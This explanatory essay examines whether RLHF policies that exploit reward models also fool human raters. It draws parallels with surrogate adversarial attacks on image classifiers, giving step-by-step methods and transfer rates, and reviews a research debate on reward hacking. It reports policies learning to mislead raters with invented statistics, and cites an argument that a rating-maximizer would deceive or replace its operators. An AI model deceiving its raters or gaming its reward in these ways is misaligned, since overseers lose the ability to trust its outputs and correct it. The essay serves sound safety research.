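# Reward models as surrogates for human raters: do outputs that fool the model also fool people?

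## What the policy is trained on, what raters say, and what is true

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. It became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of leading language models have relied on it heavily since.

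People are too slow and expensive to judge every output during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then grades the outputs of the policy, which is the language model being trained. The raters are the people who supply the human judgments, whether paid annotators or users who vote on answers.

A reward model makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy toward outputs that score well because of them. If people reading those outputs notice what the reward model missed, developers can catch the fault by checking a few examples. If the outputs fool people too, spot checks fail and human evaluations show an improvement that is not real. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes this danger and tests for it. There is a close parallel in computer security,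 where an attacker who cannot inspect a system (the target) trains a copy of it (the surrogate), searches for inputs that fool the surrogate, and tries them on the target. In RLHF, the reward model is the surrogate and the rater is the target, though nobody need intend an attack.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the next two steps as training a reward model on human preferences and optimizing the policy against it.

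To collect preferences, developers show a rater a prompt with two outputs, and the rater marks the better one. Some early interfaces offered an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one output to strongly preferring the other, but developers still reduced the answer to a win or loss before training on it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The label records only which output the rater preferred, and as Lambert points out, that output is often better than the alternative without being correct.

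To turn wins and losses into a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, though not always. In RLHF the items are outputs, and a language model with a small extra layer computes the strength as a single number, r(x, y), for an output y to a prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is then

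$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers fit the model by minimizing, over all the collected comparisons, the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is small when the output the rater chose has the higher score and grows when that output has the lower score. It is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

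Neither formula has a term for truth. Suppose raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that predicts this rate exactly must score the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher (the natural logarithm of 70/30). The higher score reflects the raters' preferences, not a fitting error.

The policy then responds to another set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured as the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

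Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same score. The policy writes n outputs to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy, but it still favours outputs that the reward model overrates, and a larger n makes such outputs more likely to be among the candidates.

Raters take no part in this last step. Developers can ask them to compare the newer policy's outputs, and Lambert cites reports on early Claude and Llama 2 models that describe several such stages of training. But between rounds of labeling, every update comes from the reward model's scores.

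### Three rewards

That leaves three quantities that people easily confuse when they say a model "got better". Wen and colleagues give each its own name and symbol.

True quality (the "oracle reward", R*) is what developers want, for example that a program works or an answer is correct. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive at the scale of training. In practice, developers collect the rater's judgment (R^human), typically from one person with limited time who takes shortcuts, misses subtle errors, and tends to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training score (R^train) is a cheap automatic stand-in for the rater's judgment. In RLHF it normally comes from the reward model.

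Much of the literature works with two of the three. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, define a "proxy gap" as the difference between the true objective and the training score. That is enough for asking whether training has gone astray. It cannot tell anyone whether a rater would notice, because the rater does not appear in it. Putting the rater back in takes one line of arithmetic:

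training score − true quality = (training score − rater's judgment) + (rater's judgment − true quality)

The rater's judgment cancels out, so the identity always holds. It is useful because it separates the reward model's failure to imitate the rater (the first bracket) from the rater's own error (the second).

Subtraction needs a common scale, which Bradley-Terry scores lack, since adding 100 to every score would change none of the predicted preferences. The easiest fix is to make all three quantities binary. True quality is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the rater's judgment is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and the reward model's score counts as 1 ("accept") above a chosen cut-off and 0 otherwise. When the reward model accepts a wrong output, the left side of the identity is 1, and so is exactly one bracket on the right. The error is private to the reward model if the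 rater rejects the output, and shared if the rater accepts it too.

An exploit is an output, or a learned pattern of outputs, that the reward model scores above its true quality. For example, a wrong answer may score highly because it sounds authoritative. Wang and colleagues list tone and formatting among the features that optimization picks up because the training labels reliably favored them. Under this definition, an exploit may or may not also fool a person.

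An artifact is an exploit that works on the reward model but not on raters. Lambert's example is a policy that repeats rare tokens (words or pieces of words) because a quirk of the reward model's training makes it reward them. Any reader would see at once that the output is broken.

When an exploit transfers from the reward model to human raters, the raters also overrate the output. Wen and colleagues report a case in which a policy trained by RLHF defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

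A habit the policy learns can fool both the reward model and raters in some cases and only the reward model in others. For example, raters might prefer longer answers up to some length, beyond which added length would raise only the reward model's score. So for a single habit or a whole training run, it is useful to ask how much of the reward model's error raters share.

### Measuring what carried over

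Testing whether outputs that fool the reward model also fool people requires a baseline from before training. Raters accept some wrong outputs from any policy, since the questions are hard and their time is short. In the same study, the policy also made up evidence before RLHF, though less convincingly.

The natural quantity to track is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. It applies to the reward model and to the raters alike. Transfer is then the rise in the raters' rate divided by the rise in the reward model's rate:

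$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{raters' rate after} - \text{raters' rate before}}{\text{reward model's rate after} - \text{reward model's rate before}}$$

Here is a case with invented numbers, all of them shares of wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accepts | 30% | 80% | +50 points |
| Raters accept | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Reward model minus raters | −10 points | +20 points | +30 points |

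Training raised the reward model's error by 50 points and the raters' error by 20, a transfer of 0.4. By the same identity, applied to changes, the other 30 points are a widening gap between the reward model and the raters. Using only the second column would give a transfer of 60/80, or three quarters, but that counts mistakes the raters already made before training as a product of training.

The ratio compares averages, so it doesn't measure whether the raters and the reward model accept the same wrong answers. With the figures above, the share of wrong answers that both accept after training could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The ratio also becomes erratic when the reward model's rate has barely changed, because the denominator is close to zero. Finally, it depends on the cut-off chosen for the reward model, so a careful study would try more than one.

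The choice of which wrong answers to count matters more than any of this. If training corrects the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the remaining wrong answers are harder to spot, and raters' false positive rate rises even though no exploit has fooled them. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Another safeguard is to train a control policy on true correctness instead of the reward model's score, which shows how much raters' errors rise when there is no reward model to exploit.

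The reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with raters on comparisons held back from its training, is much easier to measure than either bracket of the identity, but it is poor evidence about them once training has moved the policy. The held-back comparisons contain ordinary outputs, while optimization tends to produce unusual ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing benchmarks for reward models correlate only weakly with the performance of the policies optimized against them. Accuracy is least informative under over-optimization, when training continues after the score has stopped tracking what it stands for.

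### Where human-trained reward models stand in 2025 and 2026

When InstructGPT appeared, reward models trained on human comparisons were central to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. These models are now one of several sources of reward.

The biggest change came with automatically checked rewards, which developers use mostly for mathematics and code. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, without using a model of a rater. Developers still use reward models as well. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used reinforcement learning that combined checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

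On tasks without checkable answers, language models instructed to compare or grade outputs, called AI judges, now do much of the labelling that people used to do. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human raters may still have systematic weaknesses, since "low bias" here only means lower than that of AI labels. Companies still treat human preference data as a commercial advantage, and Nvidia has mixed it with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how much of each goes into their latest models.

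A more recent approach uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for one prompt, such as "names exactly five artifacts". An AI judge checks the criteria one at a time, and the system combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but says it depends strongly on the judge's quality. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) still describes a learned reward model, trained on Bradley-Terry-style comparisons, as the typical way to align a language model with what people want.

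The question of whether exploits transfer from a surrogate to the people it copies arises only when a score derives from human labels. The clearest case is a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. Some methods extract rubric criteria from pairwise comparisons, as *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, and those rubrics also qualify if people made the comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe a policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts as fitted to another model's approximation of human values. An output that exploits the judge may therefore impress people too, but the judge was not built to copy any particular group of raters. The question does not arise for unit tests. A wrong program that passes the tests has exploited them and may also fool a human reviewer, but the tests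 are not a surrogate for that reviewer.

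## How surrogate attacks work and how closely RLHF matches them

Researchers have studied surrogate attacks mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign each image one label from a fixed list. The correct label of every test image is known, so researchers can count exactly how often an attack works. They have proposed several explanations of why an input built to fool one model also fools another, and these lead to different expectations about whether human raters would be fooled too.

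### The attack step by step

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the surrogate attack closest to RLHF. The attacker can send images to a remote classifier and read the label it returns, but knows nothing about the classifier's design, parameters or training data.

One of their targets ran on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They then attacked it as outsiders would:

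1. Collect a few starting images. In one run these were 150 digits from a standard test set, in another 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train a surrogate on the images and the target's labels.
4. Use the surrogate to choose new images that will reveal more about where the target's labels change.
5. Query the target for the new labels, retrain the surrogate, and repeat. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.
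6. Take fresh images and alter them until the surrogate gets them wrong.
7. Send the altered images to the target.

Step 4 keeps the number of queries manageable. The attacker wants to find the target's decision boundaries, where a small change to an image flips its label. Random noise did not work as a source of queries, since surrogates trained on it failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues instead shifted each existing image slightly:

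$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F_{\text{label}}(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here F_label is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave to image x. The derivative shows how each pixel affects that score, taking its sign keeps only the direction, and λ is the size of the step (0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the step's direction every few rounds raised the share of test images on which a neural-network surrogate agreed with a neural-network target from 78% to 89%.

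Step 6 uses almost the same formula, with a larger step and the opposite purpose:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, c(F, x, y)\right)$$

The function c measures the surrogate's error on an image x whose correct label is y, so the attacker moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the images built using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those built using the trackpad surrogate. The researchers reported that people could still recognize the digits at this setting.

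The two surrogates recognized digits with only 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. An attacker needs a surrogate whose answers change in response to the same input changes as the target's, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a similarly poor measure of whether a reward model matches human raters in this way.

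*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the attack to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. One of the surrogates was a logistic regression, a much simpler model that scores each label by a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives the share of altered images that each service mislabeled.

| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
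| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, not products that the companies sold. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate on unaltered digits. The 800-query attack with logistic regression added about 88 percentage points of error at Amazon and 81 at Google. Amazon's documentation later showed that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the higher figure.

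Transfer rates varied much more when the researchers paired different kinds of models. A support vector machine, another fairly simple classifier, mislabeled 91.43% of the images made using a logistic regression. A deep neural network mislabeled between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on which model the researchers used to make the images.

Searching on a surrogate can work better than searching on the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on slightly altered images to harden it against attack. An attack computed directly on that classifier succeeded 10.12% of the time, while an attack of the same size computed on a surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. They explain that hardening had removed the useful gradients (the directions in which to push the pixels) but not the errors, and the surrogate still had usable gradients. Hardening against larger changes cut the surrogate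 attack's success rate to 1.31%. Human raters are an extreme case of a target without usable gradients, since nobody can compute a gradient for a person. Developers can, however, search against a reward model as often as they like.

Surrogate attacks are still used against current systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers seven attacks on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. All seven use surrogates from the CLIP family, openly available models that match images with captions, and the researchers query the targets only after optimizing the images. Because the surrogates never learned from the targets' answers, the attacks depend entirely on what the surrogates and targets already have in common.

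### Gradient alignment and simpler surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for how much of an attack carries over. Suppose the attacker changes an input by a small distance ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. The target's error then rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon \cdot \lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert \cdot \cos\theta$$

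where g_target is the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would follow its gradient directly and get ε·‖g_target‖. So cos θ is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. Gradients 60 degrees apart preserve half of it, and perpendicular gradients preserve none.

The surrogate's stability also matters. If retraining the surrogate on a new sample of similar data changes its errors a lot, the attacker has probably found a quirk of one sample. Simpler models vary less, as do models trained with strong regularization, which penalizes extreme fits to the data. Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, without querying the targets. For a given type of model, the simpler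 version was on average the better surrogate, even with only a fifth of the training data. The same pattern held for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps.

For a human rater, the closest equivalent to gradient alignment is whether small edits that raise the reward model's score also raise the rater's approval. A more confident opening sentence might raise both, while a repeated rare token would raise only the score. The stability argument suggests that developers could check a suspiciously high score by retraining the reward model on a fresh sample of comparisons from the same raters and rescoring the output. If the score drops sharply, it was probably an artifact of the original model. The argument also implies that a stable, well-regularized reward model will have fewer exploits that work only on it, so a larger share of the exploits that policies find should also work on people.

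The formula holds only for small changes. In larger models, bigger changes can transfer even when the formula predicts they won't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They found that the networks' gradients were orthogonal to one another, which by the formula should rule out transfer. Yet when they altered 100 photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, between 61% and 95% of the images built on one network also fooled another. The alterations were fairly large, averaging about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Alterations of under 2 levels transferred poorly.

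Liu and colleagues found that the networks' decision boundaries aligned well even though their gradients did not. A large enough step can therefore cross both boundaries even if it doesn't initially follow the target's gradient. RLHF changes whole sentences and paragraphs, so agreement between the reward model and raters on where a verdict flips is probably a better guide to RLHF than their agreement on tiny edits.

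### Predictive features that models share

Why would separately trained models have similar boundaries at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to patterns in the data that help predict the label but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

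$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

The feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,] > 0$$

Standard training rewards a classifier only for predicting accurately, so it will rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears if both predict "cat".

To show that these fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made barely visible changes to training images that led a classifier to give each one a wrong label. They then relabeled every image with that wrong answer, so the whole dataset looked mislabeled to a person. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and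 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when every category had its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong category.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original classifier, as one would expect if attacks transfer through features that both models use.

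Classifiers, like reward models, have some errors that other models don't share, as well as shared ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built alterations designed not to transfer and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier.

This explanation only partly applies to human raters. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both rely on a texture that people can't see, but a person who never uses that texture can't be fooled by it. A reward model, however, learns from the raters' own labels. Some features predict a rater's choice because they influence it, while others only correlate with the features that do. Suppose raters prefer careful explanations, which often contain the word "because". If the reward model rewards the word itself, the policy can raise its score by adding "because" to bad answers, which gives raters no reason to approve of them.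 But if a confident tone sways raters and the reward model has learned to reward that tone, a policy that adopts it will sway raters too. On this view, transfer depends on the particular feature, so a single rate for the whole reward model would hide much of the variation between features.

Researchers disagree about how similar the features that models use are to those that people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so they may be less alien than they look. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates hardened by training on altered images respond more to meaningful parts of a picture, and that attacks built on them transfer better to other models. By analogy, a reward model that tracks things people recognize should have more exploits that people at least notice. But raters may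 not approve of what they notice, and may mark an answer down for flattery. Both papers study image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about human raters.

### Searching on several surrogates at once

An attacker who builds an input on one surrogate cannot easily tell which of its errors the target shares. Using several surrogates is a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues needed it for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label and not just any wrong label. Targeted images built on a single network almost never carried their chosen label over to another. In outline, their ensemble attack looks for an altered image x* that minimizes

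$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x^{*})\right) + \lambda \cdot \text{distance}(x^{*}, x)$$

as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets out. J_i is the probability that surrogate i gives to the attacker's chosen label, and the weights α_i add up to 1. The last term keeps the altered image close to the original.

With this method, a large proportion of the targeted images transferred with their chosen labels. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose labels differed greatly from ImageNet's. The researchers didn't know the service's model or training data, and they built their surrogates without querying it. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) also found that training an attack on four networks instead of one significantly improved transfer to other kinds of images.

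This is probably because an input that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. By the same reasoning, an exploit that raises the scores of several separately trained reward models should be more likely to fool people. Developers sometimes combine reward models to limit over-optimization, and the exploits that still work would then tend to be ones that also fool people. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can share an error that no rater makes, such as the overvalued "because". Adding more of these models averages out random variation between training runs but does little to correct errors that come from misleading patterns in the data.

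None of these studies gives a transfer rate that would apply to human raters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that the usual test, with a single unhardened surrogate, can overestimate transfer because the choice of surrogate alone can produce a high success rate. If figures vary this much between pairs of image classifiers, they are a weak basis for predicting transfer from a reward model to a person.

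### RLHF compared point by point

The table sets the attack by Papernot and colleagues beside standard RLHF with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

| | Surrogate attack | RLHF | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | One fixed classifier | Human raters, who differ from one another | Loose |
| Where do the surrogate's labels come from? | The target's answers to queries | The raters' comparisons | Exact, if the same people are the target |
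| Who chooses the queries? | The attacker, to map the target's boundaries | Developers, usually by sampling model outputs | Loose |
| Does the search use gradients or scores? | The surrogate's gradients with respect to the input | The reward model's scores for finished outputs | Loose |
| What limits the input? | A cap on changes to a given image | A penalty on the policy's overall drift | Fails |
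| What counts as success? | A wrong label from the target | A higher score from the reward model | Fails |
| Does the target see the result? | Yes, in the last step | Only a sample, in evaluations, later labeling or use | Loose |

RLHF matches surrogate attacks most closely in the source of the labels. A reward model learns from the target's own judgments, as Papernot and colleagues' surrogate did, unlike the CLIP models used in recent attacks, which never learned from their targets' answers. The match is weaker when paid annotators supply the comparisons and different people later use the system.

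Human raters are less consistent than a classifier, which normally gives the same image the same label every time. Raters disagree with each other, and one rater may choose differently on another day. A reward model therefore approximates a typical preference across many people, and an exploit may fool only some of them. Raters can also learn, so one who has caught several invented citations may start checking citations.

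The attacker queries the target to make the surrogate match it more closely, so that the target shares more of the surrogate's errors. Developers collect comparisons for a very different purpose, to train a helpful system, but the effect can be similar when they ask raters to compare a newer policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on the answers. Raters mark down the artifacts they recognize, so the new reward model scores those lower, but the labels still reward the exploits that raters miss. The amounts of data are hard to compare. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts far exceed the 800 queries that were enough for the digit classifiers, but an essay can vary in far more ways than a small grey image of a digit.

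The search also differs. An attacker computes how each pixel should change, whereas reinforcement learning and best-of-n normally have only a score for each finished output. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can therefore find only exploits that the policy already produces occasionally, and they probably find fewer of the strange, precisely tuned inputs that a gradient search would. This should favor exploits made of ordinary language, which have at least some chance of persuading a reader.

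Some surrogate attacks use models that return a score instead of a label. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes an attack on models that rank pieces of computer code by how well they match a query. The attack raised the similarity score in more than 95% of cases across pairs of surrogate and test models, and larger gains on the surrogate generally went with larger gains on the test model. One would look for the same pattern between reward-model scores and human approval, although the test models here were programs, not people.

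In RLHF, the reward model and the rater read the same text. This also favors transfer, because the policy's exploits can at least reach both. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on raw images with attacks on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. Attacks on raw images worked about as well or slightly less well on other models. Attacks on internal representations failed on other models, even those with the same architecture.

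### A known label and an open-ended answer

RLHF differs from the digit experiments in what the attacker starts with. In the digit experiments, every image has a known label, and the cap on changes is meant to keep that label correct. An altered 3 is still a 3, so if the target calls it an 8, the attacker can count that as a mistake.

A policy writes each answer from scratch. The drift penalty restrains the policy as a whole, but it doesn't hold the quality of individual answers fixed. If a new answer scores higher than the old one, it may be more accurate, more deceptive, or both, since a policy can correct one claim while stating another with false confidence.

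A rise in human approval is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a policy answers 100 factual questions and gets half of them right. Raters accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60 answers in total. One training run raises the number of right answers to 60 without changing the acceptance rates, so raters accept 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, or 66 in total. Another run leaves 50 answers right but makes the wrong ones more persuasive, so that raters accept 42% of them. They then accept 45 right answers and 21 wrong ones, which is also 66. Approval rises by six points in both runs, and only a separate check of the answers can show which policy became more accurate.

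In attacks on classifiers, people provide that check, because an altered image counts as a success only if a person would still label it correctly. Papernot and colleagues advise against values of ε above 0.4 because people might notice the change. In RLHF, people are the target, so their judgments can't establish what is true. The criterion for success in classifier attacks also means that the success rates above come from inputs chosen not to fool people. Researchers have since built image attacks that did influence human viewers, but Amazon's 96.19% is the rate at which one digit classifier misclassified images made with another. Estimating how often raters are fooled requires showing people the outputs of policies trained against reward models and checking those outputs independently.

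## Three answers to whether the exploits reach people

The clearest arguments about whether the exploits reach people date from 2022 to 2024, and they support three answers. The first is that the exploits are mostly artifacts of the reward model, which people would reject on sight and developers can fix with more labels. The second is that the model mostly inherits them from its raters, so whatever raises the score also wins people's approval. The third is that both kinds are common, in proportions that depend on the task and the training. Each answer depends on an assumption that is easy to miss.

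### Mostly artifacts

A reward model is least reliable where it has few labels. Its scores for the unusual outputs that optimization produces are extrapolations, which need not match human preferences. A person reading those outputs knows far more about language and the world than the model's training comparisons contain, and can often see at once that something is wrong.

The argument that such failures are easy to fix came out of a disagreement. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean point out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay for the research organization FAR AI, that most plans for making advanced AI safe use one AI system to train or check another, as RLHF does with a reward model. They rate the risk of exploitation as "high" for RLHF and "low-medium" for imitation learning, in which a model only copies human demonstrations, though they describe these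 ratings as subjective.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in the comments that a fragile reward model makes RLHF more expensive but doesn't make it fail. Gleave summarized the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates.
2. Some of these outputs turn up in the next batch that raters see.
3. The raters mark them down, provided the outputs don't fool them too.
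4. Developers retrain the reward model, which stops overrating those outputs but may still overrate others.
5. After enough rounds, the reward model is robust.

Greenblatt accepted the summary except for the last step. In his view, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the current policy's outputs, not robust in general. He thought each batch of labels would let the policy train a little further before the scores went wrong.

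On this account, the problem with a weak reward model is poor sample efficiency, meaning that the system learns less from each human label. Greenblatt expected efficiency to keep improving as models grew. He also expected companies to fix these failures early, because even unsophisticated policies produce them and they make products worse. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* makes the related point that much of the earlier work on AI alignment is necessary only if RLHF turns out to be prohibitively sample-inefficient.

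*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds newer support for the claim that retraining helps. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to expose a reward model's weaknesses. Adv-RM found failures in large reward models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 340B. Adding the resulting outputs to the training data made reward models more robust and RLHF more stable. This is good evidence for step 4, but step 3 still depends on what raters notice.

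Gleave partly agreed with Greenblatt. If the process failed to converge, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one exploit to another, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". His main objection was that the number of corrections needed might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem, whereas with a reward model that generalized well from feedback it would grow only linearly.

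Suppose, as an invented example, that bad outputs can have any combination of 20 faults. If one correction teaches the reward model to mark down a fault wherever it appears, about 20 corrections are enough. If the model needs a separate correction for every combination, it needs 2²⁰, or just over a million. That is roughly 30 times the number of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model. Gleave noted that if so many corrections are needed, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

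He also doubted that RLHF would patch reward models better than deliberate adversarial training had patched other systems. Gleave and McLean give the example of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An opponent that started from random play and trained to beat KataGo won decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. Against a hardened version it needed 6%, which is about 20 times as much but still a small fraction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Greenblatt's position, however, because KataGo had to withstand any opponent, while he needs a reward model to withstand only one policy until the next batch of labels arrives.

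They also disagreed about whether people could supply labels fast enough. Gleave thought RLHF had needed few labels because it mostly brought out skills the model already had. Teaching a policy to outperform people at a task would take far more training, and the policy might exploit the reward model before raters could respond. Developers have since turned to automatic checks for mathematics and code, so this objection now applies mainly to tasks that only people can judge.

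The repair process depends on raters recognizing the exploits. Greenblatt agreed that RLHF requires people who are hard for the AI to fool, and called that "a pretty different problem". His argument therefore shows that artifacts are easy to repair, but not that most exploits are artifacts. The stronger conclusion also requires that raters usually catch the exploit with the time and tools they have.

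Greenblatt also said he was assuming a low-stakes setting. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define this as one where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance. If a chatbot writes a bad draft, for example, raters can correct the habit in the next round. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be catastrophic, and if the system acts without review, the harm may come before anyone labels the output.

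### Mostly inherited

Wen and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model trained on raters' judgments picks up the raters' weaknesses. So if rhetoric sways people, a policy that becomes more rhetorical will get both higher scores from the reward model and more approval from people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers must also predict the errors and will give higher scores to the outputs that cause them. He regards this as a fact about the environment, which a better learning algorithm would not change.

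Systematic rater errors mislead a reward model in a way that random ones don't. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time but press the wrong button at random in 10% of comparisons. The recorded preference falls to 74%, but the reward model still scores the better answer higher, and more labels make the estimate more precise. If raters instead favor the confident answer whether or not it is right, collecting more labels from them, which is the remedy for artifacts, only trains the reward model to reproduce their mistake more exactly.

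Raters' regular errors may also be easy for a reward model to learn. It could pick up a short rule like "prefer the confident answer" from a modest number of comparisons, whereas judging a claim about tax law takes knowledge of tax law. Yudkowsky's argument is about a perfect predictor of human answers, but if reward models learn simple biases first, ordinary reward models will have them too.

If the reward model predicted raters perfectly, it would accept exactly the answers they accept. In the identity that splits the training score's error in two, the model's private error would then be zero, so every exploit would transfer to people. Yudkowsky goes much further and concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them, since deceiving or replacing the operators is another way to obtain high ratings. The claim about transfer requires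 only ordinary persuasion or concealment, as in a case Gleave and McLean mention, where training produced a system that appeared to grasp an object without grasping it.

Wen and colleagues concede that fooling the training score alone is easier than fooling people. One reason is that earlier studies often used very simple scores, such as ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A policy can raise its ROUGE score while writing summaries that people can barely read. The policy also gets direct feedback from the training score and none from the raters, so an exploit has to generalize before it works on them.

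The point about simple scores also weakens the case that exploits are artifacts. ROUGE is not a model of human judgment, so unreadable summaries that score well on it are poor evidence about reward models trained on people's choices. Many of the often-repeated stories about absurd, easily spotted exploits come from scores like ROUGE. Wen and colleagues' experiment used training scores much closer to human judgment, and raters accepted more wrong answers from the model after training than before.

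The case for inheritance assumes that the reward model still resembles the raters on the unusual outputs that training produces. But reward models also have biases that don't come from raters. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) argues that reward models are less diverse when the language models they are built on share pretraining data, the text learned from before any human comparisons. Two such reward models could share a mistake that no rater made.

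It also assumes that training will exploit the errors the reward model inherited from raters before it exploits the errors unique to the model. Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score most among the outputs the policy can reach. If rhetoric adds one point and a meaningless quirk adds three, training will favor the quirk, even if the reward model has learned the raters' taste for rhetoric perfectly. So a reward model can inherit many weaknesses from people and still produce a policy whose worst habits come from errors that people don't share.

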